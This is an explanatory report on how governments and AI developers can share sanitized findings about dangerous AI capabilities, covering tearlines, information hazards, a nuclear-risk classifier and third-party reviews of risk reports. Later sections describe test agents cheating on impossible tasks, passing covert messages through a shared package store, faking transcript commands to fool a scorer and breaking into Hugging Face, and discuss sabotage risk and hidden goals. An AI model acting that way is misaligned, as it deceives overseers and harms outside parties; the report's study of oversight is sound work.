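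Readers can use these figures to estimate the true success rate. Ten attempts is a small sample, so a standard calculation based on the three successes gives a range of about 7 to 65 per cent. Another evaluator could also give a newer model the same kind of task and see whether it gets further. Neither is possible with a claim like "almost all of our classified systems". The published results leave out the solutions to the exercises, so they do not show a would-be hacker how to carry out the attack.

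The institute had an easier job than the NSA because a simulated network has no real secrets to protect. Publishing the flaws that Mythos found in a military system would help the next intruder. But the NSA could presumably have reported the sort of details that made the British evaluation useful, such as the number of systems tested, the model's starting access and how often it got in.

The table compares the five cases where officials or evaluators linked a danger to specific models or discoveries. The cryptography row includes what Anthropic and OpenAI added on 5 December.

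| Case | Capability | System affected | Numbers | Method | Confidence | Action requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK evaluation of Mythos Preview, April | Carrying out cyber attacks | Practice systems and simulated networks | 73% of expert exercises; 3 of 10 full attacks | Described, without solutions | Limits of the tests stated | Basic security measures, such as prompt updates |
| Order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 12 June | Not specified; reportedly a jailbreak | The two models | None known | Not explained to Anthropic | Not stated | Suspend access for all foreign nationals |
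| Accounts of Mythos tests, June | Finding flaws, or breaking in | Unnamed classified systems | "Almost all"; "within hours" | Not described | The two accounts differ | None |
| GAO's covert tests, November | Helping to plan attacks | Four named chatbots, not matched to results | Four tests, each under 12 hours | Outlined, without prompts | Few tests and no baseline | Nothing binding on developers |
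| Cryptography warning, 2 December | Finding weaknesses in cryptography | Some current methods, not named | No attack cost or lost margin | Tests of unreleased models | "Current assessment", with no level given | Move to post-quantum methods, in six steps |

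## How a sanitized report can still reveal the dangerous part

On the day the NSA published its December warning, cryptographers began trying to infer what it had left out. They had only the published texts, and their guesses may have been wrong, but a foreign intelligence service could study the same texts with more people and more time.

Intelligence agencies are used to this problem when they protect sources, and Directive 209 helps writers by listing what they may cut. But the list has no category for technical content that is dangerous in itself.

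ODNI also tells agencies to write tearlines "for the broadest possible readership". A wide readership makes sense once the source is protected, but if the text describes a dangerous method, each new reader adds a little risk.

Pistillo and Stix suggested that government AI institutes protect information more tightly as the capability it describes gets closer to an agreed red line, and classify it if necessary. This rule would suit AI findings better because the protection would depend on what the model can do, not on how the government found out about it.

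### Which cuts protect whom

The invented report on Model M needs both kinds of protection. The table shows what the agency left out of the first unclassified version.

| Part of the report | What the agency left out | Whom the cut protects |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The model's help | The model's name, the step and the test numbers | Mainly the public |
| (b) The informant's account | Everything | The informant |
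| (c) The way of asking | Everything | The public |
| (d) The filter | How it works | The public |

The sentence about the group's three failures could endanger the informant but would not help a stranger make a weapon. The sentence about the way of asking could help a stranger make one without endangering the informant, so an editor trained only to look for sources might approve it.

### How the danger comes back

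Bostrom divides information hazards into several types, and three apply here. A "data hazard" comes from specific details, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, the blueprint of a bomb, or the chemical step in Annex A. These details are usually the easiest to recognise and cut.

An "idea hazard" can remain in a sanitized report, because a general idea may be enough for someone who can work out the details. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. Readers of the unclassified text on Model M still learn that an AI model gave correct guidance on part of making a chemical weapon, and a group that had given up on chatbots might try again. The added risk depends on what readers already believe. After GAO's report on four well-known chatbots, the news that some unnamed model can help would surprise few people. It would be more dangerous to reveal that a model had solved a problem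 experts thought it could not.

An "attention hazard" arises when someone points to a dangerous idea, even one that is already public. Bostrom explains that there are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker faces a "vast search task" in finding a good one. Suppose the step in Annex A appears in an old chemistry textbook. An attacker would have to find that page among millions, and a tearline that cited it would spare them much of the search. Officials therefore cannot assume that a detail is safe to repeat just because it is already public.

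Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. A reader who sees a gap in a tearline where the method should be can infer that a method exists and that the government fears it. A tearline that reads as complete reveals less, but its readers may not know there is more to ask for.

The mosaic effect is harder to control because it depends on texts the writer may never see. The agency approved one unclassified text with Model M's test numbers, and offered another that named the model. Either might be acceptable by itself, but if both leaked, an attacker would know which chatbot the numbers described. The official approving the second text should compare it with the first and with anything the developer and other agencies have published, but no official can know everything an attacker has collected.

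### Counting the clues

Clues that look harmless can quickly narrow an attacker's search. Suppose an attacker knows that Model M has one weakness, which involves one of eight scientific topics and one of eight ways of asking. The attacker has 64 combinations to try and no reason to prefer any of them. If an agency then publishes a notice that names the topic but not the way of asking, only eight combinations remain.

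Information theory measures this narrowing in bits. One bit halves the number of possibilities, and the notice halves it three times, from 64 to 32, 16 and then 8:

log₂(64 ÷ 8) = 3 bits

A month later the developer publishes a notice that describes the way of asking but not the topic. By itself, this notice would also leave eight combinations and give the attacker three bits. Together the two notices leave one combination, so the attacker has all six bits. Each writer could truthfully say that their own notice, taken alone, left eight possibilities open.

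The time a notice saves the attacker may matter more than the number of bits it reveals. If the attacker needs a week to try each combination, finding the right one takes 32.5 weeks on average without any notice, 4.5 weeks after the first and one week after both. If the developer needs ten weeks to repair the model, an attacker without a notice has about a 16 per cent chance of finding the weakness before then. After the first notice, the attacker is certain to find it in time, because trying eight combinations takes at most eight weeks. The developer's engineers can use the same clue, and they may be able to try all eight at once.

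Real attackers rarely start with 64 equally likely guesses. If they already suspect a topic, they learn little from a notice that names it, but a notice that rules it out may save them months of wasted work.

For that reason, nobody outside can quantify how much the December cryptography warning revealed. Its reference to "some" systems in current use ruled out very little. The unnamed official in the Hindustan Times story narrowed the search by excluding Anthropic's lattice papers, and the companies narrowed it further by excluding the post-quantum standards. But this mostly left RSA and elliptic curves, which any foreign codebreaking agency would already have been studying.

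The warning may have given away more as an idea hazard. By 5 December, it was public knowledge that two companies had separately used AI models to find real weaknesses in mathematics that experts had studied for decades. A government deciding whether to pay for a similar search would have learned that it could succeed. The NSA could have hidden this by talking only about quantum computers. It had already been urging organisations to prepare for those, as WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* points out, but many had not upgraded. The agency probably had to reveal that something new had happened to get them to hurry.

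### The hydrogen bomb in the library

Howard Morland's 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive* was a mosaic that one person put together by hand. Morland (2005) describes how he did it. In January 1978 he asked a university physics seminar whether anyone knew the bomb's secret, and a student gave him an answer that turned out to be partly right. He read encyclopedias, interviewed five prominent scientists and took unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made the bomb's components. He was stuck until a veteran of the wartime bomb project commented on a drawing from one encyclopedia, and Morland saw how it might fit with a drawing from another. By December he had a diagram to publish. An MIT professor had given his graduate students the same puzzle for years, and none had solved it.

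The government considered parts of the article Restricted Data, and it argued in court that it could censor even public information "if when drawn together, synthesized and collated" it threatened immediate and irreparable harm. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, and he gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to pick out what was relevant and guess correctly. He compared Morland's work to that of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

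Warren worried that a medium-sized country could use the article as "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He noted that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked an elementary point about chain reactions for about a year. He did not think the article would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many scientists. On this view, the article was dangerous because it could save a capable reader time, which is also how the notices about Model M helped the attacker.

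The lawsuit then made more of the secret public. Scientists at a government laboratory sent a senator a letter listing the published sources that gave the secret away. The Energy Department classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on weapons tests on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library. The government replied that a reader would need Morland's article to understand the report. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen who had worked out his own version of the secret.

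Morland had chosen not to seek a clearance, so he could not read the secret briefs that his own side's lawyers filed. In September, after the case had ended, he read redacted copies. He learned from them which three concepts the government had been trying to protect, and they helped him see where his description was wrong. The magazine ran his original article in November and printed a full page of his corrections a month later.

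This is Morland's own account, and he wanted to defeat the secrecy law. Only people with clearances can say whether his corrections were right. But his story suggests that a tearline's writer could easily make the mistake of judging a report by what it would teach an ordinary reader. Whoever redacted the court papers presumably did this, but Morland had already worked out most of the design and only needed to know which parts to change.

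### The influenza papers

In the H5N1 influenza dispute of 2011 and 2012, the government had no power to censor, and it tried to arrange something much like a tearline with a restricted annex. H5N1, or bird flu, rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. The World Health Organization had confirmed 615 cases and 364 deaths by February 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Two teams with American government funding, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to study how influenza might spread between people. The teams sent their papers to *Nature* and *Science*.

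The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) added that the government was working on a way to give the full details securely to people "with a legitimate need".

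The proposed cuts addressed the data hazard but not the idea hazard. Until then, scientists had not known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, and both teams had used well-known techniques, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). A skilled laboratory could have learned from the shortened papers that this was possible and started its own experiments.

The cuts also removed details of the genetic changes, which some experts hoped to look for in wild viruses as an early warning of a pandemic. Others thought surveillance was too weak to make use of them, or feared that watching for these changes would make people miss different ones that were just as dangerous.

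The secure system was never used. Experts who met at the WHO in Geneva in February 2012 favoured full publication and saw legal obstacles to restricted access. The Congressional Research Service explains that an international agreement links countries' supply of virus samples to a share in the benefits of the research, and that some countries might have stopped sending samples if the US government had withheld the results from them. Board member Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) that the government "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good way to share the details internationally and no agency would take on the job.

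At the end of March, NSABB reversed itself. It voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. The failed system was one reason. The majority had also concluded from the authors' clarifications that the data were not "immediately enabling", and thought publication would help surveillance and international cooperation. The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's revised paper would still allow misuse in the near term. CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies* reports that the complete studies appeared in May and June.

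It is hard to say how much the lack of a system for sharing such information with selected people influenced the vote. Berns thought it mattered, while the official findings put more weight on the lower danger. Both the majority and the dissenters said such a system was still critically needed. But *Nature*'s editors decided that in future they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers.

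An agency with a dangerous AI finding would have fewer readers to organise, but it would still need to set up the restricted channel before relying on it. If it publishes the safe part first and the channel never opens, it will have given attackers the idea without giving defenders the details.

### A test for release

The board's members disagreed mostly about how much the papers would help someone misuse the virus, and how much they would help public health. An official deciding whether to release a notice about a weakness can make a similar comparison with four estimates:

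- **k** is the chance that attackers will find the weakness without the notice, including the chance that they already know it.
- **a** is the extra chance that the notice gives them.
- **u₀** is the chance that the weakness is still open when they try to use it, if the agency says nothing.
- **u₁** is the same chance if the agency releases the notice.

The notice helps when it lets defenders fix the weakness before attackers who would have found it anyway can exploit it. It does harm when attackers learn of the weakness from the notice and exploit it before defenders fix it.

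Benefit to defenders = k × (u₀ − u₁)

Added help to attackers = a × u₁

The official should release the notice if the first number is larger. Both numbers are changes in the chance of a successful attack, so the harm from an attack cancels out if it is the same on both sides of the comparison.

Suppose two officials agree on everything except k. The values are invented.

| Estimate | First official | Second official |
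|---|---|---|
| Attackers find it without the notice (k) | 20% | 5% |
| Extra chance from the notice (a) | 5 points | 5 points |
| Still open if the agency says nothing (u₀) | 80% | 80% |
| Still open after the notice (u₁) | 50% | 50% |
| Benefit to defenders | 6 points | 1.5 points |
| Added help to attackers | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Decision | Release | Withhold |

The notice lowers the chance of a successful attack from 16 to 12.5 per cent for the first official, but raises it from 4 to 5 per cent for the second. The decision changes when k is a little over 8 per cent, so it depends on an estimate of what attackers know or will soon discover. An intelligence agency is better placed than anyone else to make that estimate, but may still be guessing.

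Cutting more detail does not always make a notice safer overall. Suppose the first official removes so much that engineers can hardly use the text, and the chance that the weakness stays open falls only from 80 to 75 per cent. The benefit drops to one point. If attackers can still work out as much as before, the added help to them rises to 3.75 points because the weakness is more likely to stay open, and the notice now fails the test. It would barely pass if the cuts also reduced the attackers' extra chance from five points to one.

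The result of this arithmetic depends on the quality of the estimates. The Congressional Research Service found no generally accepted way to calculate the probabilities in the influenza case, and thought analysts could reach different but equally valid conclusions. Judge Warren dealt with his uncertainty by comparing the possible mistakes. If he wrongly stopped the article, someone could later correct the error, but if he wrongly allowed it, the result might be nuclear war. He called this a "disparity of risk". The NSABB also thought some dangers were so great that no benefit could justify publication.

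An official who accepts this reasoning would want the benefit to exceed the added help by a wide margin before releasing anything that could lead to mass deaths. But the reasoning is easier to apply to a magazine article than to a weakness in an AI model. Warren saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details, so he thought withholding them would do little harm to safety. If an agency stays silent about Model M and an attacker finds the weakness, the resulting deaths would be as irreversible as deaths caused by releasing the information.

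### If attackers will find it anyway

Critics of secrecy would say that officials usually set k too low. While an agency edits its tearline, attackers may be making the same discovery, and the people who could repair the weakness don't know about it. Two companies had separately found the weaknesses disclosed in December, which gives this argument some support. The three agencies behind the joint statement expect such capabilities to spread to criminals and America's adversaries, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Attackers might also steal the discovery, a danger CBS News raised about any code-breaking methods AI companies develop.

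AI models may also make it easier to fill in what an agency has cut. A model could probably have done Morland's reading in an afternoon, although it could not have toured the factories. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well models can reconstruct the missing parts of a technical report. The nearest evidence comes from cryptography, where models have helped to find weaknesses that nobody had described to them. Completing a report should often be easier than that, because its author has already confirmed that there is something to find. But a computer can check many mathematical guesses quickly, while a guess about a chemical or biological step may need a laboratory and someone who knows how to use it.

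If models do become good at this, both k and a will rise. Attackers will be more likely to find a weakness without help, which favours releasing a notice, but they will also learn more from each clue in it.

The argument about rediscovery therefore supports warning people early more than it supports giving everyone the full details. Only one company can repair Model M. A private notice to that company with the full details would speed up the repair and add little to what attackers know, unless it leaked. If other developers' models had the same weakness, the agency would have to notify them too, and each new recipient would make a leak more likely.

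Once the developer has repaired Model M, u₁ and the added help from publishing the way of asking are both close to zero. If no other model had the same weakness, the agency could then release that part of the report for researchers to study. It would still have to withhold the chemical step in Annex A, because that step works just as well without the model.

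## What developers and researchers can learn from a downgraded report

The agency's first unclassified text about Model M, the chatbot in the invented report, is three sentences long. In it, the agency says that an AI model could help untrained people with part of making a chemical weapon and that a filter blocked the help. A chief executive might learn enough from this to call a meeting, but an engineer who had to retrain the model would not know where to start.

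The table covers six things a developer or researcher might want to do with the text. Its last column covers the two fuller texts that resulted from Homeland Security's request. One includes the test numbers and the type of filter, and the other, for Model M's developer, names the model.

| Task | Least information needed | Do the three sentences supply it? | Do the fuller texts? |
|---|---|---|---|
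| Deciding whether to delay a release | The model, the kind of weapon, how much the model helped and how sure the agency is | Partly: only the kind of weapon and the confidence | Yes, for Model M's developer |
| Building a misuse classifier | Signs that separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, and someone who can check the labels | No | No, though they say what the filter screens |
| Writing a new test | The skill to test, what counts as success, and how well people do without the model | No | Partly: the comparison but not the step |
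| Retraining the model | Examples of bad answers, and of similar questions the model should still answer | No | No, but the developer can look for examples |
| Reproducing the finding | The model version, the step, the way of asking and the scoring rule | No | No |
| Checking whether the government is right | The evidence, or the word of a trusted person who has read it | No | Partly, if the developer finds the same problem |

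The first row changes most when the agency adds a little detail. Suppose Model M's developer is about to release a successor. The developer cannot tell from the three sentences whether the warning concerns its own product. From the fuller texts, it learns that nine of twelve untrained people got past the step with Model M and two of twelve without it. If the model made no difference, a gap that large would turn up by chance about once in 80 tests. The sample is small, so the true improvement could be anywhere from about 18 to 78 percentage points, but even an 18-point improvement would justify delaying the successor while engineers investigate.

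A university laboratory writing a new test could copy the design, with twelve people in each group, but would have to choose its own step. If it chose an easy one, both groups would succeed and the laboratory might wrongly conclude that the model gives no help. The agency learned something important by finding a step where novices usually fail, but that step is the detail it most needs to hide.

To retrain Model M without making it useless to pharmacists and farmers, developers need pairs of similar questions, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. A classifier needs the same distinction, and an agency has found a way to supply it for classifiers.

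### The nuclear classifier

In April 2024, experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after American nuclear warheads, began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed that nobody had used such an advanced model in a top secret environment before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The testers later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

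After about a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that could help distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Transcripts of successful attempts would have been a more obvious choice, but they might well have contained Restricted Data. According to Anthropic, the NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that it could share with the company's team, though Anthropic does not say what that level was. Like a tearline, the list left out the secret material behind it, but the NNSA wrote it for a single company with a specific task.

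Anthropic's staff turned the indicators into a classifier. To test it, they used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless. They ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. Artificial prompts suited both sides because the NNSA had secrets to keep and Anthropic did not want to hand over its customers' conversations.

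Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025. In preliminary tests it caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly.

These three figures reveal a little more than Anthropic spelled out. If every mistake was a missed concerning prompt, then concerning prompts must have made up nearly three-quarters of the test:

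(100 − 96.2) ÷ (100 − 94.8) ≈ 0.73

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. If the published figures come from a set of about that size, only around 80 prompts were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in five chance of raising no false alarms on 80 of them.

A 2 per cent error rate would matter a great deal in practice, because most people who ask about nuclear weapons are not trying to build one. If 10 out of 100,000 nuclear conversations were dangerous, the classifier would probably flag nine or ten of them, along with about 2,000 harmless ones.

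Anthropic ran into false alarms once it began using the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for real traffic, and the red team's prompts were its only specific example of a successful catch.

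Outsiders cannot check much of this, because neither organisation published the indicators and the NNSA both supplied the example prompts and approved the labels. The test therefore showed that Anthropic had built what the NNSA asked for, but not whether the NNSA had asked for the right thing or whether a real weapons programme would phrase its questions like the examples.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a more basic objection. According to the institute, she calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Howard Morland's work on the hydrogen bomb is a reason to doubt this, since he worked out most of how the bomb works from encyclopedias and factory tours. But Khlaaf is right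 about an important gap in the published figures, which measure how well the classifier recognises a worrying question but not whether Claude could have answered it.

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. Its partnership with the NNSA became uncertain in early 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses of Claude. In March, Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that an NNSA spokesperson had said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company. The outcome of the review for the nuclear work does not seem to be public. Anthropic could presumably keep running the classifier without the NNSA, but it would have nobody to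 update the indicators or check new labels against classified knowledge.

### What a developer can do with a hint

Once Model M's developer knew that the problem involved Model M and chemical weapons, it could start work before any agency sent it a list of indicators. It could hire chemists to write questions about many stages of production, test them on a copy of the model with the safeguards off, and then see which dangerous answers still got through with the safeguards on. Its customer records might also show people who had rephrased a question after a refusal and then got an answer.

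An academic chemist with the same hint has only the public chatbot. If it refuses a question, she may not know whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter. If she keeps asking about nerve agents, the company may close her account. By contrast, Anthropic gave government testers at CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute direct access to its classifiers' scores, so they could see how close an attempt had come to setting off a filter and adjust the next one. They were in touch with the company every day during critical phases.

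Despite the developer's advantage, its engineers might repair a different weakness and assume they had dealt with the one in the warning. They might also find nothing, perhaps because an earlier update had already fixed the problem or because they had searched the wrong part of chemistry. As the NNSA's checking of labels suggests, the developer could send the agency a list of the failures it had found, and the agency could say whether the list included the right one. Even a one-word answer would reveal something about the secret finding, so an official would have to approve its release, but it could keep the developer from stopping too early.

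Confirming a warning is also easier than refuting it. If the engineers find that Model M guides a novice through a dangerous step, they have good reason to believe the agency, even if its warning was about a different step. But the agency may still be right if they find no such help, so a developer that doubts the warning needs some other way to check it, and the academic needs one even more.

### Letting someone else read the full text

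An outsider could read the whole document and tell the public whether the shorter version is fair. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done this for Anthropic several times. In October 2025, it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers a report on the risk that Claude models might carry out sabotage. According to the review, METR had seen drafts with and without the redactions.

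METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The report asked whether the model might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding flaws in code. It did not cover people using the model to make weapons. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers saw:

- the full report, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version
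- a draft of an internal Anthropic review of the report
- answers to more than two dozen questions about specific parts of it

Anthropic had labelled four of the cuts as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted this, though it said one of the four was really just commercially sensitive. Anthropic had made the fifth cut for "public safety reasons", to which METR would have added "operational security". METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted material had not greatly influenced METR's conclusions.

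METR made no such judgment about what Anthropic had told it privately, and some of that did change its mind. Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded the model for seeking power. METR at first considered the public evidence about this a significant problem, but Anthropic's answers persuaded it the problem was minor. Anthropic also told METR that a test of whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out harmful side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. The public could learn this from METR's review but not from the report itself.

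The reviewers also caught a statement that was accurate but incomplete. According to the report, none of 16 Anthropic employees thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. But a separate Anthropic document showed that three had at first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after a follow-up, which METR worried might have pressured them. A tearline's writer could leave out context in the same way.

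METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but not with all the reasoning. It was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It also said it was more confident overall because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

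Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review or veto it. In the end, METR rephrased one minor point about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. Anthropic could not easily have vetoed the review quietly, because it had let METR say publicly that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

METR has since extended the practice. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers another Anthropic report, draws again on the five redacted passages, so a reviewer that returns to the same company can build up private knowledge. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Readers who cannot see the redactions can still use that report's opening statement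 that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

A reviewer of a classified report on Model M could write a similar sentence for its tearline, but would first need a clearance and an official's agreement that the reviewer had a need to know. Someone would also have to judge the chemistry, which METR's work for Anthropic did not require. The verdict itself might reveal sensitive information. If the reviewer said that the cuts hid evidence of an urgent threat, the group in part (b) of the report could guess that it was being watched. If the reviewer said only that the tearline was fair, readers would have to trust that the reviewer had taken the group's omission into account.

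Anthropic has also tried using a model for this job, letting an instance of Mythos 5 search internal documents, messages and code, then asking it whether a draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and its output began with a disclosure that Mythos 5 had a conflict of interest as a Claude model. An agency could run a model on a classified network to compare a tearline with the original, so that it wouldn't need to clear another person. This would be a useful check for careless omissions, but it would do little to persuade a sceptical outsider, who would have to trust the agency's choice of model and its account of the answer.

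### The Hugging Face report

Delegated checking can also produce much more than a verdict. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate at its offices. They spent six days there over three visits and published their findings on 26 August.

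METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the public a detailed account based on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of tests in which a model must break into software through one specified flaw. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that received one looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages.

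About 1,200 agents used this message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They soon worked out how to produce the secret text that proves a successful break-in, but believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting it the wrong way. Hundreds worked together on ways to fool the scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. Roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts contained at least one such fake.

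A safety researcher can learn a lot from this without seeing the original files. She could give some agents an impossible task and a shared folder, and watch whether they start to cooperate. By contrast, she would learn from METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report that the redactions were reasonable, but she would find little in it to build an experiment on.

OpenAI could allow so much detail partly because the danger came from the agents' conduct. There was no informant to protect, and describing how agents recruited one another does not teach readers to make a chemical weapon. OpenAI could still redact anything that was not already public. It also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, on intellectual property grounds, so METR paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases.

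OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. The agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems, but METR could not investigate that or check OpenAI's plans to prevent another incident. METR also did not see OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* before it came out, so it could not vouch for the company's version of events.

The investigation shows why a reviewer should ask how the evidence was chosen. On the first two visits, METR worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out that this search might have missed things, and OpenAI invited it back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some from the first set. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that sent it. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their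 transcripts produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Someone checking a classified AI finding could similarly ask for a random sample of the tests, in case the report described only the most alarming ones.

Even with this access, METR could not read everything. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, so the researchers relied on AI agents to analyse them. The agents made mistakes, some of which the researchers missed for a while. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had given a misleading account.

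The work cost about $400,000 in computing credits, provided by OpenAI, which also turned off the filters that had been stopping its model from analysing hacking. Few university laboratories could have done the same work, even with every transcript.

### When researchers cannot see the methods

Many scientists would object that a sanitized finding is not really a scientific result. They normally judge a result by how the experimenters got it, and trust it more when someone else repeats the work. The figures on Model M look persuasive, but readers of the unclassified text can't tell whether the people who used the model had more laboratory experience than the others, or whether the judges knew who had used it. GAO, by contrast, described how it ran its chatbot tests, so Anthropic was able to complain that they had no baseline.

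Supporters of limited release can reply that a reviewer can check some of the methods on readers' behalf, as METR did with the survey of 16 employees. Researchers can check more of them using substitute tasks that are safe to publish but similar enough to the dangerous task to be informative.

One kind of substitute tests knowledge, as the WMDP benchmark does. Nathaniel Li and colleagues, who released it in 2024, wrote more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge related to building weapons, or a precursor to it, and the researchers removed sensitive ones before publishing the rest. For Model M, an agency's chemists might instead choose a task, such as synthesizing a harmless dye that novices find difficult for similar reasons. A university could then compare people making the dye with and without the model, and publish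 every detail.

Another kind tests refusals. Researchers could train a small model to refuse all questions about beekeeping, then study which ways of asking get around the training. If indirect questions get the model to talk about beekeeping, they may also get other models to talk about nerve agents. The researchers can publish their transcripts because the answers contain only information about beekeeping.

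But someone has to show that results on the substitute carry over to the real task. A model that helps people make the dye might not help with Annex A's step, and only people who know the step can compare the two. Developers also train their models much harder to refuse weapons questions than they would train a small model to refuse beekeeping questions, so the safeguards may fail in different ways. Outsiders would have to take an agency's word that a substitute was good, and they were trying to avoid relying on the agency's word.

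A very good substitute can also be dangerous. If the agency announced that the dye was difficult for the same reason as the step in Annex A, a skilled chemist might infer the step. The agency could avoid this by choosing a looser match, but the results would then be less informative about Model M.

Substitutes are least useful when a finding surprises the experts. Suppose Model M had suggested a way around the step that no chemist had considered. Nobody outside the government would know what to imitate, and an agency couldn't describe the method well enough to imitate without revealing it. A reviewer could still read the report, but very few people would have both the expertise and the clearance, and many of them would probably already work for the government.

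Neither reviewers nor substitutes can fully replace the original evidence for a researcher who wants to know why Model M failed. She would need to run the exact wording in Annex B on the version that failed and look at what happened inside the model. The agency might release the wording once the developer had repaired Model M, but by then the developer may have withdrawn the old version. She could then run the test only if the developer had kept a copy and let her use it.

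## Proposals for sharing AI threat findings

Studying a failure like Model M's requires cooperation from both the governments that hold the secret prompts and the companies that hold the models. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Rebecca Hersman (2026) proposes a permanent centre where they could work together. She once ran the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, and now works at GovAI, which studies how to govern AI.

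Hersman wrote in July, soon after the government's order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had restored access on 30 June after an agreement with the government, but she thought the two sides had been playing a "pickup game", making up rules as they went without an agreed set of facts. Her proposed AI Threat Fusion Center would give them rules, staff and secure rooms before the next emergency.

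### A centre with a small cleared staff

Hersman expects security clearances for company staff to remain slow and limited to US citizens. The centre would therefore rely on a small core of cleared experts, some possibly on loan from AI companies. A few other people could get one-time briefings on especially sensitive matters. To reach more readers, she calls for tearlines and "time-driven downgrading", which presumably means lowering a report's classification on a schedule.

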